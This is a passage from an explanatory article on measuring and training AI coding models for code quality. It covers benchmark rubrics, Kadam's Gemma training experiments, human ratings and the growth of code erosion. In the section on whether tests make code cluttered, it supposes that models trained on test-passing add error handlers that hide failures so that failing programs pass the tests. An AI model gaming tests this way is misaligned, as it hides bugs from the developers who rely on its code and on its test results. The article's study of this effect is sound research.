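| Gets the normal price from `postage` | Non-blocker | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has a docstring | Non-blocker | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | | **0.90** | **0.70** | **0** |

This works like a correctness gate, except that blockers can also cover quality. If the maintainer made reuse of `postage` a blocker, the copied table would score 0 too.

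One real task asks for a C++ helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The warning looks the same on screen, but it will be split in two if someone later changes where the helper sends its text. The maintainer had classed this as a blocker. Like the fault in the surcharge program, it causes a problem only when the code changes.

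Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more repositories, with 43% more blockers. Some of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug everywhere it occurs, so they concern correctness more than readability. These are scores from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published in November, alongside those for Terminal-Bench, whose tasks tend to specify the required result in much more detail:

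| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2% | 65.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| SWE-2.1 | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.9% | 38.8% |
| Muse Wonder | 25.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 24.1% | 24.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 19.9% | 59.7% |

Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. Opus 4.8, for example, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in the original and 46.5% on the corresponding set in version 1.1.

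Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't leak into training data, which also prevents outsiders from inspecting the rubrics. To check the rubrics, task writers tried to get high marks with bad solutions, and wrote four solutions of differing quality to see whether the scores distinguished them. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer misclassifications of any kind. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak baseline, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including leakage checks and any hidden requirements that the tests assume.

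### What outsiders can't infer

A higher FrontierCode score doesn't necessarily mean cleaner code. The average score is

share of solutions that clear every blocker × average score of those solutions

A model that clears the blockers on 60% of tasks and averages 0.75 on those tasks gets the same 45% headline score as one that clears them on 50% and averages 0.90. The second model writes better code when it succeeds, but the headline score doesn't show this. Publishing the average on cleared tasks separately would help, ideally for tasks that both models solve.

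The agent software around a model can also affect the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that models run in different programs, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

Gains are hard to trace to a quality reward. SWE-1.7 beat the Kimi model it started from by 12.2 points on FrontierCode 1.1, which grades quality, and by 8.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. For SWE-2, the gains were 5.8 and 4.5. Both models improved slightly more on FrontierCode, but they also improved on Terminal-Bench, and a point doesn't represent the same amount of progress on both. SWE-2.1 then gained 17.2 points over SWE-2 on FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition attributes much of its improvement in coding to work on general intelligence and long tasks, so a large gain on a quality benchmark may not require a new quality reward.

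The comparison with Kimi K3.1 is more suggestive, because SWE-2.1 scores over twice as high on FrontierCode but almost 10 points lower on Terminal-Bench. General ability therefore can't be the whole explanation. Cognition's training may have rewarded the qualities that FrontierCode grades, but it may equally have used similar tasks or fitted the model to the agent software it runs in. Cognition also wrote the benchmark and applied the same engineering principles in training, so FrontierCode isn't a fully independent measure of its models.

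An ablation would settle much of this. The developer would train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same computing budget, one with the quality reward and one without it. Programmers would then compare working solutions from both copies without knowing which copy wrote which. Cosine would need further runs, each leaving out one of its four penalties, to find out which ones mattered. Each run is expensive for models this large, which may be why launch posts rarely include ablations.

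### Do tests make code cluttered?

Cognition and Cosine both blame training models to pass tests for some of the clutter in AI-written code. Cognition describes verbose code and needless error handling, while Cosine describes oversized patches, reimplemented functions and complexity that builds up even though every test passes. Both companies sell models as the remedy, so they have a commercial interest in this explanation.

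Rewarding passing tests could plausibly lead to the extra error handling. The price list in the section on linters had a bare `except` that skipped any parcel causing an error. If a test includes a 40 kg parcel, the version without the handler crashes and fails, while the version with it prints the other prices and may pass. If an extra handler makes one failing program in fifty pass and doesn't affect the rest, it raises the average test reward by 0.02, and the reward doesn't account for the extra difficulty for a reader. Tests can also discourage such handlers. `postage` has to reject heavy parcels, so a test that expects the rejection will fail if a handler hides it.

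There is little direct evidence for this cause. REAL's test-only runs barely changed the two larger models' type-checking results, but type annotations differ from clutter, and those models were small. SWE-1.6 had far more reinforcement learning than SWE-1.5 and wrote fewer unnecessary tests and documents, but Cognition had also changed its training recipe. Improta and colleagues found that AI-written functions often lacked error handling that the human versions had, so over-defensive code isn't universal.

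Kadam cites a SonarSource analysis in which a newer model passed more benchmark tests but wrote more severe bugs. A related SonarSource paper found no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. Kadam treats the analysis as weaker evidence because it is industry data. Neither study compares a model before and after training on tests.

Different kinds of clutter may also have different causes. An extra error handler can help code pass tests, while a comment that repeats the code has no effect on the results. Some judges and preference models, however, give higher scores to code that is longer or has more comments. A model may also learn clutter from its fine-tuning examples, particularly if an earlier model wrote them. To isolate the effect of tests, researchers could train a model with tests as the only reward, save copies at intervals,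 and give each copy the same new tasks. They could then delete each error handler in turn and run a thorough set of tests to see whether it was useful.

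## Whether the trained models write clearer code

Many experiments with quality rewards, including REAL, measured the result with the same analyser or judge that had supplied the reward. Two experiments also had people evaluate the code. Annotators clearly preferred the trained model's programs in one, but human ratings barely changed in the other.

### What would count as evidence

Testing whether the trained model writes clearer code requires at least a measure that was not part of the reward. The comparison also has to give the trained and untrained models the same number of attempts. A developer can get better code from an untrained model by sampling several programs and keeping the best, which researchers call best-of-n sampling, so training is worthwhile only if it beats this method. The comparison also has to account for differences in code length.

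Ratings are still evidence only about readability. For comprehension or maintainability, people have to work with the code.

Few studies come close to showing whether the trained models write clearer code. Kadam's review includes 124 studies of training, many of them aimed at speed or security. Only 21% used any human evaluation, and only 15 measured a quality other than the one they targeted.

### Three ways of training the same models

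Kadam also ran the most careful comparison so far, on two versions of Google's open model Gemma 4. One has 31 billion parameters. The other has about 26 billion but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token. Each went through three kinds of training:

- Fine-tuning imitated programs that passed their tests and had no findings.
- DPO used pairs of passing programs and preferred the one with fewer findings.
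- Reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward for passing the tests with no findings.

The findings came from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, a tool that looks for packages with known vulnerabilities.

For each new task, every model wrote four programs. A ranker discarded those that failed the example tests in the prompt, then kept the one with the lowest weighted count of findings. The untrained models went through the same procedure, so a trained model couldn't win just by having more attempts. Here are the averages on tasks from RACE and NoFunEval, two benchmarks whose prompts ask for qualities such as clear names or short functions:

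| Model | Training and selection | Issues per 1,000 lines | Issues per program | Cognitive Complexity | Judge's score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | None, one program | 26.5 | 1.01 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| 31B | None, best of four | 19.2 | 0.64 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| 31B | Fine-tuning, best of four | 16.7 | 0.56 | 8.5 | 4.54 |
| 31B | DPO, best of four | 15.1 | 0.55 | 8.7 | 4.51 |
| 31B | Reinforcement learning, best of four | 12.9 | 0.43 | 8.4 | 4.51 |
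| 26B | None, one program | 28.9 | 1.13 | 9.7 | 3.96 |
| 26B | None, best of four | 20.7 | 0.73 | 9.9 | 4.27 |
| 26B | Fine-tuning, best of four | 18.1 | 0.70 | 9.6 | 4.37 |
| 26B | DPO, best of four | 16.7 | 0.60 | 9.7 | 4.19 |
| 26B | Reinforcement learning, best of four | 14.0 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 4.44 |

Reinforcement learning cut the number of issues per 1,000 lines by about a third in both models, compared with the best of four outputs from the untrained models. The 95% margin is only about 2 issues per 1,000 lines, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Padding the programs with extra lines can't explain it either, because the number of issues per program fell by nearly as much. But the issues were counted with SonarQube, which imports reports from the same three tools that supplied the reward, so the count isn't independent of the reward.

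The more independent measures changed much less. Cognitive Complexity fell by about half a point in both models, which is within the margins of error of 0.9 and 0.7. The first judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored the reinforcement-learning version 0.17 points higher on the 26B model and about the same on the 31B, after a correction for length. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also scored the reinforcement-learning version higher on one of the two models. DPO removed a fifth of the issues in the 26B model's code, but the first judge's score fell slightly.

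One reason may be that readers would see little improvement. A typical program in this test has about 35 lines, and reinforcement learning removed roughly one issue from every five programs.

The ranker had also produced most of the available gain without any training. Choosing the best of four programs raised the judge's score by 0.74 points on the 31B model and 0.31 on the 26B. So a count of findings can be useful for choosing among programs that a model already writes, even if training on the same count adds little. But part of the ranker's gain may have come from discarding programs that failed the example tests, since a judge may mark down visibly broken code.

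The same pattern appears in security, where tests can check the result. On a set of security-related prompts, reinforcement learning lowered the share of programs with a security finding by 8 to 9 percentage points compared with the best of four samples from the untrained model. But on two benchmarks that run security tests or attacks against the code, neither model improved by more than the margin of error.

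Kadam separately retrained the 31B model with ten methods from the literature, including REAL and fine-tuning on smell-cleaned code. Seven of the ten improved every targeted measure compared with a single program from the untrained model. Only three did when compared with the best of two programs from that model, and none did when compared with the best of about four. Most of these methods target security or speed, and readability was measured by Pylint's score, so the results are better evidence of the value of a fair baseline than of whether training makes code clearer.

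### Training without the ranker

Since the trained models used the ranker too, the comparison shows what training adds to selection. A developer who takes the first program a model writes may care more about what training does alone. Kadam's supplement gives the issues per 1,000 lines for different numbers of samples:

| Model | Training | One program | Best of four | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
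| 31B | None | 26.5 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| 31B | Fine-tuning | 24.8 | 16.7 | 14.2 |
| 31B | DPO | 20.6 | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| 31B | Reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| 26B | None | 28.9 | 20.7 | 12.8 |
| 26B | Fine-tuning | 28.1 | 18.1 | 10.7 |
| 26B | DPO | 24.4 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 26B | Reinforcement learning | 20.2 | 14.0 | 6.2 |

With one program per task, reinforcement learning reduced issues by 8.7 per 1,000 lines in the 26B model's code but by only 2.9 in the 31B model's, where DPO did better. Fine-tuning hardly helped either model. Simply asking for better code instead raised the count by 4 to 7 issues per 1,000 lines in all four models that Kadam tested.

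On this measure, an untrained model with 16 samples did about as well as a reinforcement-learning model with four, so training roughly replaces a fourfold increase in sampling. The saving in compute could matter a lot to a company serving millions of requests, but it doesn't show that the code is clearer. The supplement gives single-program results for complexity and judges' scores only for prompting and retrieval, so we don't know whether an independent measure would favour the trained models without the ranker.

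### Correctness on old and new problems

Training for fewer findings would be a poor bargain if the programs stopped working. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Problems | Model | Untrained, one program | Untrained, best of four | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 31B | 96.1 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 26B | 89.2 | 86.4 | 88.7 | 90.5 | 92.9 |
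| LiveCodeBench, early 2025 | 31B | 69.9 | 74.4 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, early 2025 | 26B | 77.1 | 79.7 | 82.3 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| Contests after 1 July 2026 | 31B | 27.7 | 29.1 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Contests after 1 July 2026 | 26B | 23.0 | 24.1 | 24.0 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| DeepSWE, whole repositories | 31B | 15.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| DeepSWE, whole repositories | 26B | 10.2 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 10.3 |

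HumanEval+ is the only problem set here that is older than the models' training data. When each model wrote one program per problem, the share of problems the 31B model solved was 7.7 percentage points lower after reinforcement learning than before. The 26B model's share was 3.7 points higher, which is within the margin of error.

The ranker didn't cause the 31B model's loss. With one program per task, the model scored 86.7% after reinforcement learning and 80.4% after DPO. DPO also removed the most issues from these programs.

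On the three newer sets, no trained model differed from the untrained best of four by more than the margin of error. Kadam offers two explanations for the 31B model's drop on HumanEval+. The model may have seen those problems before, so that training disturbed answers it had memorised. It may also have had more room to fall than to rise, since it started at 96%. The newer results fit both explanations, but their margins of error are wider, at about six points on the 2026 contests, so they can't rule out a modest loss. Teams planning this kind of training therefore have reason to test it on recent problems of their own.

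### The human ratings

Kadam rated 440 programs for readability and maintainability on a scale from 1 to 5, with a written description of each level. An engineer at the same company rated 383 of them. Neither knew which model or method had produced each program. On average, programs from reinforcement learning scored 0.07 points higher than those from best-of-four sampling without training, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.26. The average gain over the same baseline was 0.05 points for fine-tuning and 0.02 for DPO.

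The result is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 0.19 points to a gain of 0.33, and a gain that large on a five-point scale would matter to anyone who reads code all day. The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because the margin is a single figure for all the methods, while trained versions exist for only two of the four models in the study. If the sample covered the methods evenly, it included about 20 programs from models trained with reinforcement learning.

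The ratings didn't separate the other methods either. Every technique in the study, including plain instructions to write better code, came within 0.19 points of the untrained best of four. The test would have missed most modest improvements from any source, so these results don't prove that training failed.

The two raters agreed moderately well (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They may have recognised some of the methods from patterns in the code. They also share an employer and perhaps a coding style. Three more engineers, who checked 114 of the programs, work for the same employer.

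Across all 440 programs, Kadam's own ratings had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of issues, so programs with more issues got much lower ratings. This may be consistent with the weak result, because the sample mixes four models of very different ability, many tasks, and both working and broken code. The number of issues could track clarity closely across such a mixture and still be of little use for comparing two good solutions to the same problem, as GRPO does.

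### How both human results can be right

In the blind comparison by Robeyns and Aitchison, annotators chose the program from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of pairs. The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| | Qwen experiment | Gemma experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3 billion parameters | 26 and 31 billion |
| Comparison model | Trained on tests, without the quality reward | Not trained further |
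| Selection before comparison | None reported | Best of four by findings, for both |
| Correctness after training | Passed more tests | Depended on the model and problems |
| What people did | Chose the better of two programs | Rated programs from 1 to 5 |
| Who they were | Annotators described as experts | The author and a colleague |

Selection is probably the most important difference between the Gemma and Qwen experiments. In the Gemma experiment, the ranker had already removed many of the untrained model's untidy programs, so training had less to improve. The Qwen comparison didn't separate correctness from quality, so correctness may also have influenced its annotators.

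A choice between two programs is also more sensitive than a rating. Suppose developers compare pairs of programs for the same task, and the difference in perceived clarity has a standard deviation of half a point across pairs. The trained model's program would then win 56% of pairs if the average gain were 0.07 points, 66% if it were 0.2, and 75% if it were 0.33. All three gains are within the Gemma experiment's margin, and the 75% win rate is close to the preference in the Qwen experiment.

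Kadam didn't train a Gemma model on tests alone, so any difference from the untrained model combines the effects of the quality reward and of extra training on programming. Robeyns and Aitchison included that control but lacked Kadam's ranked baseline. A firmer conclusion would need both controls, but the most plausible reading of the evidence so far is that a quality reward makes a small model's first attempts visibly tidier and adds much less to a larger model whose output someone already filters.

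### Whether later changes become easier

Neither experiment had anyone modify the trained models' code, so the only evidence about later changes to code comes from models that weren't trained for readability or maintainability.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 coding agents on building programs and then repeatedly extending them as the requirements grew. Its 36 problems contain 196 checkpoints. The specifications force the agent to make design decisions but let it choose the code's internal structure, so a bad early choice can cause trouble later. No agent solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints.

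The researchers measured verbosity and structural erosion, a score for how far the code's structure has decayed. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. The gap mentioned at the start, between the agents' code and human-written open-source projects, may come partly from differences between the tasks. The trend toward worse code is harder to dismiss because the open-source projects got worse less often and by smaller amounts over their histories.

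Instructions to write good code lowered initial erosion and verbosity but didn't slow their growth as the program was extended. Suppose erosion starts at 0.40 and rises by 0.03 with each extension. If better instructions lower the starting point to 0.31, erosion reaches 0.40 after three extensions and keeps rising at the same rate. A reward that scores single, finished programs could easily have the same limit, since it doesn't depend on how the next change goes. To reward slower decay, training would have to include later changes.

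*SWE-CI* (2026) found a related gap when it compared models' successful solutions to maintenance tasks with the developers' own. The models' code did well on Pylint's style score but worse on the Maintainability Index, and the models changed fewer lines. The paper concludes that the code is clean on the surface and complex underneath. The index is a weak measure of maintainability, but it usually favours shorter code, so length doesn't obviously explain the models' lower scores. Perhaps the models added new logic to existing functions where the developers reorganised them. If so, a Pylint reward would target style, which models already handle well.

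Kadam also cites a study that compared GitHub projects that adopted the Cursor editor with similar projects that didn't. Development sped up at first in the projects that adopted it, but the gain faded, while static-analysis warnings and code complexity rose and stayed high. Untidy code could have slowed later work, although other causes could produce the same pattern.

An obvious next step would be to run the quality-trained Gemma models on SlopCodeBench. Kadam reports erosion only for the versions without quality training, 0.57 for the 31B model and 0.56 for the 26B. Both models solve so few repository tasks, though, that a stronger model would be a better test.

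### Stronger models already write cleaner code

Kadam also measured single programs from thirteen current models, with no extra training. The models that solved more of the 2026 contest problems had fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, with a correlation of −0.96. Leaving out the three weakest models changes it only to −0.93. The judge's score rose with ability too (0.90). In a separate comparison, models that solved more DeepSWE tasks had less erosion on SlopCodeBench (−0.97). Here are six of the thirteen:

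| Model | Contest problems solved | Issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's score | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 21.4 | 4.30 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 21.1 | 4.34 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.3% | 24.3 | 4.12 | 0.41 |
| MiniMax M3 | 41.1% | 26.1 | 3.88 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 26.5 | 3.74 | 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 29.2 | 3.55 | 0.57 |

Strong models may write clearer code because of their general ability, or because their developers also trained them for quality, as several say they do. The correlation between ability and clarity can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that a reward for clarity is unnecessary.

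Failing programs may also account for some of it, because the issue counts and judge's scores include them and weaker models write more of them. FrontierCode reports correct solutions separately, which allows a rough check. Dividing each model's overall score by its share of correct solutions suggests that those solutions earned about 90% of the available marks for Opus 5.5 and 92% for both MiniMax M3 and Gemma 4 31B. This isn't a clean comparison, because stronger models also solve harder tasks, but it gives no sign that their working code is better written.

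The thirteen models also show what happens to a measure once a model trains on it. With the same best-of-four procedure, the results were:

| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive Complexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.3 | 7.3 | 4.73 |
| Gemma 4 31B after reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 4 26B after reinforcement learning | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.44 |

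The two small models now write cleaner code than Opus 5.5 by issue count, but not by complexity or the judge's score. Opus 5.5 was also the judge and may favour its own style, but that can't affect the complexity figures. Issue count tracked ability almost perfectly among models that hadn't trained on these analysers' findings in this experiment, but stopped tracking it for the two that had.

### An experiment that could decide the question

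A decisive experiment could build on the ablation proposed in the previous section by training one copy of a capable model on tests alone and another on tests and quality. Training need not be the main expense, since fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on both Gemma models cost Kadam about $2,200 in total.

Both copies would then write programs for 100 new tasks that both can solve, as checked by thorough hidden tests. Developers who don't know which copy wrote a program would each make 12 changes, all to different programs. The change requests should be based on what real projects later needed, and researchers should finish choosing them before seeing any of the code. Otherwise the requests could unintentionally favour one design, as a price rise could favour the postage table over the surcharges.

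The main result would be the time to a change that passes both the old and the new tests. Researchers would usually compare the logarithms of the times, so that a saving of 10% counts equally on short and long tasks. The standard error of the difference between the two copies is then roughly

standard error = √(2σ² / n + τ² / T)

- σ is how much the log times vary for the same program, after allowing for each developer's usual speed.
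- n is the number of changes made to each copy's programs.
- τ is how much the benefit varies from task to task.
- T is the number of tasks.

With 100 developers, there would be 1,200 changes, or 600 for each copy. If σ is 0.5 and τ is 0.2, which a pilot would have to check, the standard error is √(0.5/600 + 0.04/100), or about 0.035. A 10% saving in time is 0.105 on the log scale, three times the standard error, so the experiment would detect it about 85% of the time. It would usually miss a 5% saving. If the true saving were zero, the margin of error would be about 7% either way, small enough to rule out a 10% saving in most cases.

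At 20 minutes per change, the work would take 400 hours. A third copy, trained on tests and a reward for short code, would add 600 changes and show whether the quality reward does more than make code shorter.

The same developers could rate how clear each program looks before they start changing it. If their ratings don't predict how long the change takes, preference data is a poor source of maintainability rewards, and collecting more pairs won't fix that. Researchers could also have a weaker coding agent attempt every change. If the agent also fails on the programs that slow people down, later experiments could test thousands of programs with agents and use people only for occasional checks.
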